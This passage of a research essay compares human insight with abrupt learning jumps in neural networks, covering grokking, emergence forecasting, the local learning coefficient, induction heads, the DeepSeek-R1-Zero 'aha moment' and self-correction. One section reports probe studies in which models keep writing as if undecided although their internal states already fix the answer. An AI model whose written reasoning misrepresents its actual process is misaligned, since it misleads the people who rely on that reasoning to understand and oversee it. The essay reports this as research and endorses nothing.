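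The evidence for restructuring is even stronger if the old method disappears. In the addition network, excluded loss on the training examples rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while ordinary loss on them stayed low. The network still answered correctly but had come to depend on the new method. The weights then shrank sharply as the network lost what it had memorised. The likely cause is weight decay, a rule that constantly pulls weights towards zero and so favours the method that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network did not learn to solve new examples.

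This is unusually complete evidence of restructuring, and it also distinguishes the restructuring from the jump. The network built its new method over thousands of passes through the training data, but performance on new examples jumped only when the network discarded its old method, so dating the restructuring by the jump would put it much too late.

However, a learner can restructure a task without losing the old method. A child who learns to multiply can still add the same number repeatedly, and Reddy's network memorised common items while it looked up rare ones. If both methods remain, researchers can show that the task was restructured by finding out which method the network uses for which problems, and when that changed.

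### The same standard for people

Research on human insight rarely meets this standard. Psychologists cannot remove a mechanism from a solver's mind and see whether the solution disappears. Usually the most they can do is give a hint. Kilov describes experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980) in which people first read a story about a general who divides his army and attacks a fortress along several roads at once. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

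In one experiment the story was part of a memory task, and only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant. In two others, the researchers told people to use the story. Everyone solved the problem in one, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in the other. People who could use the story but didn't until they were told to resemble the networks that could draw small blue circles but did not do so when asked in the ordinary way. Failure to transfer an idea is therefore weak evidence that a person has not understood it. But a hint may supply part of the solution, so success after a hint does not show that the person had already restructured the problem.

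Psychologists have better evidence that old approaches get in the way. In chess studies that Kilov cites, the first four puzzles shared a pattern. Experts used it again on the fifth puzzle and overlooked a better solution that less experienced players found. This error shows which method the experts were using. To show restructuring, researchers would also have to observe them abandoning that method and check that their errors on related puzzles changed.

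Researchers can sometimes measure a change of representation in the brain. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of associations between symbols. Through trial and error, both species could develop a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. People could also develop it within minutes after spoken instructions. This links a new representation to a new ability, but the instructions gave people the key idea. An equivalent test of insight would need recordings from before and after people found a solution themselves.

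Someone who solves the four-tree puzzle by planting a tree on a hill is not assuming that the ground is flat, but the answer alone does not show whether they gave up that assumption or considered hills from the start. Psychologists often have to infer restructuring from evidence like this. If such evidence is enough to show restructuring in people, it would be inconsistent to deny that the addition network restructured its task, since researchers have identified both of the network's methods and followed the change from one to the other.

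## Whether a jump can be predicted from earlier signs

If something measurable reliably changes before a jump, the jump seems sudden only to someone who tracks performance alone. The phase-transition view of insight predicts signs of instability before a person finds a solution. If the same signs preceded jumps in networks, that would be the strongest evidence yet that human insight and network jumps are the same kind of change. The signs would have to be fairly specific, though, because almost any change from failure to success includes a period of mixed results.

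The signs that precede a jump depend on why the plateau lasts. If the network is in an attractor that slowly weakens, it should recover more and more slowly from disturbances. If it is leaving a saddle, nothing pulls it back, but the part it is learning grows throughout the plateau, so a measure of that part should rise before the jump. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a third possibility, in which random variation in training eventually pushes the network out of a stable state. The logarithm of the average wait is then proportional to batch size divided by learning rate. Researchers could predict the average wait, but a single escape from an attractor that has not weakened should come with little warning.

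### Forecasting a threshold from smaller models

The best-known forecasting method for jumps across model scale uses fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its input may still improve if it trains on the task. The more task data it gets, the weaker the model can be. The method has four steps:

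1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all perform at about chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, and test the results.
3. Fit a curve to all the scores, with a threshold that depends on the amount of data.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, and read off the threshold there.

The curve is a flat line that bends upwards:

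score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score before the bend, A is the slope after it, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. The "emergence law" describes how E moves with the number D of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted together with A and B.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters. They then compared its predictions with the thresholds they observed when they included models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the observed one. They also left out the later checkpoints of the small model to see how early a prediction could succeed:

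| Task | Extra training computation between the forecast and the threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A margin of 0.1 is generous, since Snell and colleagues estimate that an improvement of 0.15 in the LLaMA 2 family corresponds to an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. They also compared different forms of the law on these same four tasks, so its accuracy on a new task may be lower. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although another based on weaker checkpoints succeeded.

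The larger models already existed when Snell and colleagues made these predictions. They made one forecast about models that did not exist, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2% on it, and they used the law to estimate a threshold of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a model of that size on the same data.

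Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method shows that models that look equally incapable can differ in how close they are to a threshold. A similar test for people would record how large a hint each person needs to solve a problem. But Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or exposes an ability it already has, and the same uncertainty would apply to hints.

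### The local learning coefficient

Other researchers look for signs in the shape of the loss around a network's current weights. The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss much. Suppose a network with two weights is at a minimum of the loss, and consider the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, the area they cover shrinks roughly as

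area ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. (The full formula can include a logarithmic factor.) If the loss rises as a² + b², the area is a disc and λ is 1, so a hundredfold smaller ε means a hundredfold smaller area. If b has no effect and the loss rises as a², the area is a strip, λ is ½, and the area shrinks only tenfold. If the loss rises as a⁴, which is flatter still, λ is ¼. The coefficient therefore reflects how flat each direction is, as well as how many directions are flat. In a large network, researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

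The idea that this coefficient marks stages of learning comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. For a learner that weighs all possible solutions by Bayesian rules, the cost of a solution after n examples is approximately

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 30. The first is preferred up to about 20,000 examples, and the second after that. A steady increase in data can therefore change the preferred solution abruptly. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which does not select solutions in this way, so the theory is only an analogy for it.

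Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided training wherever the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in each stage. In a language model with about 3 million parameters, they found these:

| Training steps | What changed |
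|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use the position of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The second model had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and in the next two stages got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Its fifth stage also matched no known change in the model's structure or behaviour.

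The coefficient has the advantage that researchers don't need to know in advance what a network will learn. But Hoogland and colleagues searched for matching changes after they drew the boundaries, and a small model changes in so many ways that some matches are easy to find. The agreement with the known order in which induction heads form is more convincing. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that changes in the coefficient caused the changes in ability. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

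A possible explanation comes from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the coefficient ranks the memorising and generalising solutions, while training dynamics govern the move from one to the other. If so, the coefficient could indicate where a network is likely to end up but not when it will get there.

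### Few direct tests of critical slowing down

Direct tests of critical slowing down in network training are rare, and none of those described here gives good evidence that it precedes a jump. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) ran an early, related test. They trained a network to predict how a balance scale will tip, then looked for signs of stage transitions, such as spurts and two-peaked scores, that Van Der Maas and Molenaar had drawn from catastrophe theory in *Stagewise cognitive development*. The network showed no evidence of stage transitions, although similar tests on data from people had been positive. The study covered only one kind of early network, and many later networks have learned abruptly.

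Salah and Yevick (2025) tested rising variance more directly in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*. Their small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. At each checkpoint they held the weights fixed, ran the test 100 times, each time with a random 30% of units switched off, and calculated the variance of the accuracy. The variance stayed near zero while the network only memorised, rose as it began to generalise, and fell once it had generalised fully.

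Salah and Yevick call this rise a precursor, but it began at the onset of generalisation and peaked during it. Such a peak can occur without a loss of stability. If a network has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is ½. The variance therefore peaks whenever accuracy climbs from 0 to 100%. A better candidate for an early sign was a regular pattern in the network's representations of the numbers, which appeared after about 300 passes through the data, about 150 passes before accuracy on new examples started to rise.

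Other signals also coincide with the change they are supposed to announce:

- In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), the variance of a model's accuracy on single problems peaks at the jump, as p(1 − p) would lead one to expect.
- *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a peak in the sensitivity of correlations between units at an early transition, and the transition fades in larger models.
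- *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) finds slowing down in the text a model writes. At certain levels of randomness in word choice, the share of proper nouns takes longer to settle. This slowing appears at about the same training step as the transition itself, and it concerns the generated text, not the network's recovery during training.

A true slowing before a jump is possible in theory. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) shows that in a simplified model, training near a critical point can slow so much that each halving of the distance to the minimum takes four times as long as the one before. Other systems speed up before a transition instead. According to *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019), variance and autocorrelation fall if the attractor narrows before the switch.

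### Signs found by looking back

The search for other early signs has concentrated on grokking, where the delay before generalisation leaves plenty of time for a warning. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured whether the order of training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, while another takes them in reverse. The signal is

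defect = distance between the two results / (length of step A × length of step B)

If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. A large defect means the loss surface is strongly curved. Critical slowing down, by contrast, comes from a surface that gets flatter in some direction.

Xu trained transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised on the command task and in all 15 that did so on the bracket task. Disturbances that increased the defect made networks generalise sooner on both tasks, which suggests that it helps cause the jump. Such disturbances had no such effect on an earlier arithmetic task. A second signal, based on how the weights moved, came before the jump on the bracket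 task but after it on the command task.

The rise is less useful for saying when a jump will come. In slow runs the warning came 90 to 97% of the total time in advance, so the alarm went off almost as soon as training began. For the command task, Xu fitted the formula

lead = 0.149 × (time of the jump)^1.18

This cannot hold for long delays. For a run that generalises after 115,000 steps, about the slowest Xu observed, it gives a lead of roughly 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began.

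Some signs predict whether a network will generalise at all. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that slow oscillations in the first few passes through the data distinguish the runs that will grok later. *Less is More* (2025) finds that in runs that grok, neighbouring representations come to vary in fewer directions. The overall size of the weights is less helpful, because *ILDR* (2026) reports that it usually shifts at or after the transition.

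A signal chosen after the outcome is known can easily look more predictive than it is. Researchers know when the jump occurred, can try many measures, and may never count the false alarms. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal changes preceding changes in behaviour is retrospective. The usual progress measure has the same weakness, because researchers derive it from the mechanism in the trained network and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

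A stronger test applies a rule to runs that were not used to design it. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) calibrates a formula on 20 runs and predicts the delay in nine others with an average error of 15.1%. Refitting the formula to each run lowers the error to 5.1%, but that figure only measures how well the formula describes runs it has already been fitted to.

### A forecast made in advance

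Induction heads are the most predictable case so far. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for when they form:

training tokens needed = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by about 55% but lowers the number of training steps by about 23%. Model size made no significant difference. The predictions correlated with the observed times at .986, though these included the runs used to fit the formula. It also gives the same answer for every random seed.

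Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a jump would occur in individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The jump, when a model became good at copying repeated sequences, came between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The early sign was the formation of the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. The jump came a median of 975 steps after this head's score passed a fixed level, and the order in which the heads formed across runs almost perfectly matched the order of the jumps (a rank correlation of .977). A training-loss threshold ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Early improvement in copying was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−.03).

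To count false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire the skill, because either their text had no repetition or they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then finalized the rule, including a 300-step forecast window, before training new networks. The jump fell inside the window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language.

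Two further experiments exposed the rule's limits. In a language where knowing the previous token is useful for its own sake, the head formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, so every alarm was false. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well removed these false alarms. And when Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and jump more than doubled. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the jump, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one:

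step of the jump ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 thus predicts a jump near step 5,950, with a window from step 5,550 to step 6,800. This rule passed a blind test on five new runs.

These are real forecasts, and an exception to the pattern Barez and colleagues describe. They concern one ability in small networks and depended on knowing the mechanism beforehand. Howe's attempts to forecast without that knowledge went badly. One general signal seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but a confirmation test showed that it mostly detected the experimenter's intervention.

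### Instability and half-built mechanisms

The early signs studied in people differ in kind from those in networks. The studies of gears and blackboards measured how variable or unpredictable people's behaviour became, not whether it was getting closer to the solution. The previous-token head is part of the solution, so its appearance is evidence that a network is building a particular circuit, not that an old state is becoming unstable. Good forecasts of induction heads therefore don't support the idea that human insight and jumps in networks both involve a loss of stability.

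A closer human counterpart is the growing attention that solvers in some experiments paid to the crucial elements of a problem before they found the answer. This is still an indirect sign, since a person working on a matchstick puzzle can look at the right matchstick without knowing what to do with it.

Each field could borrow a test from the other. Psychologists could give people unsolvable puzzles that look ordinary, as Howe did with networks, and count how often variability rises anyway. Machine-learning researchers could slightly disturb a network's weights at several points on a plateau and time its recovery, as psychologists might time a solver's recovery. If part of the disturbance grows instead of fading, the network is probably leaving a saddle rather than a weakening attractor.

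## Whether sudden learning resembles solving a single problem

The transformers in Howe's forecasting experiment became good at copying after thousands of training steps, each on a different batch of examples. Someone working on the four-tree puzzle thinks about a single problem, usually for minutes, and an insight solves it. A training jump instead changes how a network handles a whole class of inputs, and it doesn't occur during work on any particular problem.

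This difference limits which features of insight a training jump can have. Although a training plateau resembles an impasse, a person at an impasse has tried everything they can think of, while gradient descent can nearly always take another step. Researchers have also found hidden progress during several of the plateaus they examined. The loss serves partly as a goal because it sets the direction of each change to the weights, but it is part of the training program, and the network does not need to represent it. A person knows roughly what a solution would have to achieve and can tell that they haven't found one.

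A network can lose an old method during a training jump, as when the network that learned to add by rotation lost its memorised answers. Only the researchers have the earlier checkpoints, so the network cannot compare its present method with the old one and notice the change the way a person does.

### Discoveries made over many trials

Some human insights also apply to a class of problems. Students discovered the odd-even rule after a series of gear problems, and people in the dot task needed many trials to find the colour shortcut. Each trial was a new problem with the same hidden regularity, so the discovery changed how people handled all later trials, much as a jump during training changes how a network handles later inputs.

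This reply works well for insights of that kind, though critics doubt that they are insights, because nobody was stuck. People can also think about a rule between trials, and most of those who switched abruptly in the dot task could say afterwards that they had used colour.

People also learn from the problems they solve. Someone who solves a puzzle by thinking of planting a tree on a hill will probably remember the trick and approach the next puzzle differently. Language models usually separate solving from learning, because their weights stay fixed while they answer a question. A model that changes course while answering therefore resembles a person solving the puzzle, but without the learning that follows.

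Such a change can happen without words. *TACIT* (2026) describes a small network that gradually transforms its input into a solution path. The network made no visible progress for 68% of the transformation, then produced nearly the whole path within the next 2%. *TACIT* compares the period without visible progress to an impasse and the jump to an aha moment, but also infers that the network was doing useful computation during that period. If so, the network was not stuck.

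### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. The training method, GRPO, then scored each answer against the others:

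advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by having it answer each question several times and making the answers that scored above average more likely. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The phrase "aha moment" refers to two different things in the paper. One is a passage written by an intermediate version of the model while solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides twice, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation, squared both sides and proposed squaring them again, which repeats its first approach. The published extract ends before the model reaches an answer. It shows the model going back to check its work, but not finding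 a new way to see the problem.

The other "aha moment" happened across training, when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. The word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI interprets this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned. However, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and reports that performance and answer length both jumped as a result. The longer limit may also have contributed to the spikes in "wait".

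The total count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose more gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. Answers also grew much longer. On a separate set of mathematics questions, outside researchers found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long as the original model's. If DeepSeek-AI counted reflective words per answer, they may not have become a larger share of the text.

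### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

The outside researchers, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), tested whether reinforcement learning had created the behaviour at all. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, they gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models that had received no reinforcement learning. They collected 40,000 answers from each model, at ten levels of randomness in word choice, and searched them for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". All the models they list except Llama-3.1-8B produced such phrases.

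Many of these reflections were useless. Some confirmed or corrected an answer, but others introduced errors or repeated earlier reasoning. In one of the Qwen models, the phrases appeared mostly in wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also offer an ordinary explanation for the surge in answer length that others had taken as a sign of an aha moment. They trained a small model on a game that required combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The model received a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. Until step 88, it mostly learned to finish in time and use the format, so its answers got shorter. After that, trying more combinations increased its reward, and its answers got longer.

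In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek-AI trained further to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They found that it already reflected on its work, in one case writing "Aha!" before trying a trigonometric identity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often. To see whether reflection helped, they took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate than answers without it. This is weak evidence against reflection, since answers with reflection were more accurate on slightly more than half.

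These results rule out the claim that reinforcement learning created self-correction in DeepSeek's model. They are consistent with Liu and colleagues' more modest claim that reinforcement learning turns mostly useless reflection into effective reflection.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

A model can also learn to reason better without learning to say "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models in which the word was almost absent. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems, MATH-500, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the runs, the word still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards. One model with 32 billion parameters improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. (Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.)

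Models usually pick up the word "wait" from training text. In OLMo-3, a model whose training stages are public, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a stage that included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised it to about 12.7. But in another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to use "wait" often and then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

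They measured the use of a word, but a model can reflect using other words or none. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) similarly notes that one replication of DeepSeek's training produced complex self-correction without any mention of an "aha".

The word "wait" can still be a sign of an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so for 47.1% of the partial solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, these rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became a better sign of an error, although the model also used it more often when nothing was wrong.

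### Whether changing course helps

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for actual changes of strategy. They trained models with GRPO on cryptic crosswords, mathematics or Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. They saved checkpoints every 50 steps and sampled more than a million answers. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether each answer abandoned one strategy for another, and agreed well with human judges (a kappa of 0.79).

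| Model | Task | Answers that changed course | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
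| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The last row is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives DeepSeek-R1's rate of changes as no more than 0.25%. DeepSeek-AI also reports that the model solves 97.3% of the same mathematics problems under its own test conditions.

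The other rows show that changes of course were rare and that mathematics answers containing one were usually wrong, but they do not show that changing course did harm. A model has more reason to change course on a hard problem, and people who get stuck on a puzzle also solve it less often than people who don't. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared answers to the same mathematics problem, the smallest model's accuracy gap between answers with and without a change shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because attempts that are already going wrong are the ones that most need a change. In crosswords, where clues are written to mislead, answers with a change were correct more often, but the advantage was not statistically significant when answers to the same clue were compared.

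They also defined a stricter "aha" that depends on both the model's progress over training and its work on a single problem. All earlier checkpoints must mostly fail on the problem and rarely change course while working on it. At the current checkpoint, the answers in which the model changes course must be more accurate than the average answer. Such events were very rare and did not become more common late in training, but the models learned little during training. The smallest model improved only from 31% to 35% accuracy on mathematics and never learned to solve Rush Hour.

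Prompting a model to reconsider worked better. A second attempt, with an added instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", raised the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Some of that gain may come from trying again rather than from the instruction.

### Better ideas that models drop

Mathematics problems may be a poor place to look for changes of approach. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.03 aha moments per problem on MATH-500 and 0.53 on rebus puzzles, in which the shape, position or sound of words and pictures stands for a phrase. Psychologists use rebuses to study human insight because solvers often have to reinterpret a clue.

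Researchers gave 400 rebuses to eleven recent models and tracked each model's candidate answers and the evidence it cited. Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. These results are better evidence of useful self-correction than the mathematics results because they compare first and final answers within the same attempt.

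The models also dropped between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better interpretations they found, depending on the model. In a third to two-thirds of the attempts in which a model pointed out a conflict, it made no effective revision. However, Guo and colleagues judged the interpretations against an answer key, and dropping a better one may have been reasonable for a model without that key.

In an exploratory test that resembles studies of fixation in people, Guo and colleagues restarted models from the point where they had detected a conflict, either with or without their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, the models kept their wrong answer significantly less often but reached the right one only slightly more often. A model's own earlier text can apparently keep it fixed on a bad idea.

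### Signs inside the model

When a model writes that it has changed its mind, it could just be imitating human reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the model's text with its internal states. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those states which of four options the model would eventually choose. On many easy questions, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the start, while the model went on writing as if it were still undecided.

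Backtracking and sudden realisations seem to occur more often when the model is really uncertain. In 215 of 522 answers from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Changes of mind of some kind made up 2.0% of the steps in these answers, compared with 4.5% in the rest. This difference does not support the paper's stronger claim that such passages occur almost exclusively in answers with large internal shifts.

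The timing of the reconsiderations was also inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1, they were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction on one set of questions but not on another. In a second model, they tended to come before the shift, and the results changed with the length of the window the researchers used. So these measurements do not show whether the words reflect an internal change, help cause it, or just occur in the same answers.

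A single case comes closer to insight. On a question about Python 3, the probe predicted with about 90% confidence an answer based on the rules of Python 2. The model then wrote that the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. But the probe tracks which answer the model will give, not how it represents the problem. A person can likewise change their answer after spotting a slip without seeing the problem differently. To show restructuring, researchers would need to probe for the assumption itself, such as whether the model is treating the ground as flat.

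### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training with problem solving, because the model works on one problem at a time and the results then change its weights. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an abrupt jump during this kind of training. A model with 4 billion parameters had to write programs that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The researchers had invented the programming notation, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training text. At first, it failed all the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

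Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because when every answer in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

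A rare ability that becomes common could produce the same curve. Suppose that a model already has a method that works and uses it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where training adjusts z in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Then p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². Starting from 1%, it takes 95 units of time to reach 10% and another 27 to reach 90%. Starting from 0.1%, it takes 1,000 units to reach 10% and the same 27 after that. The shape of the curve therefore cannot show whether the ability is new.

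The 128 failed attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles are more informative, because 12,800 failures in a row mean the model's average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, unless the ability was so rare that it was of no practical use. Some researchers hold that view because base models often match trained ones when given enough attempts. The model probably did have some of the component skills, though, and the warm-up strengthened them before the jump.

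*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of similar jumps when training mixes short and long problems. Reward on the long problems stays near zero and comes mainly from lucky guesses, which teach the model little. Practice on the short problems, even after the model has mastered them, keeps improving internal features that it also needs for the long ones. Success on the long problems then rises quickly. In this account, practice on easier problems ends the plateau, whereas a person at an impasse often has only the one problem to work with.

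Sun and colleagues also tested how far skills learned by reinforcement learning transfer to new problems. Trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on new combinations of skills. They did much worse when a problem required a qualitatively different approach, such as finding the special starting conditions under which a bouncing ball repeats its path exactly.
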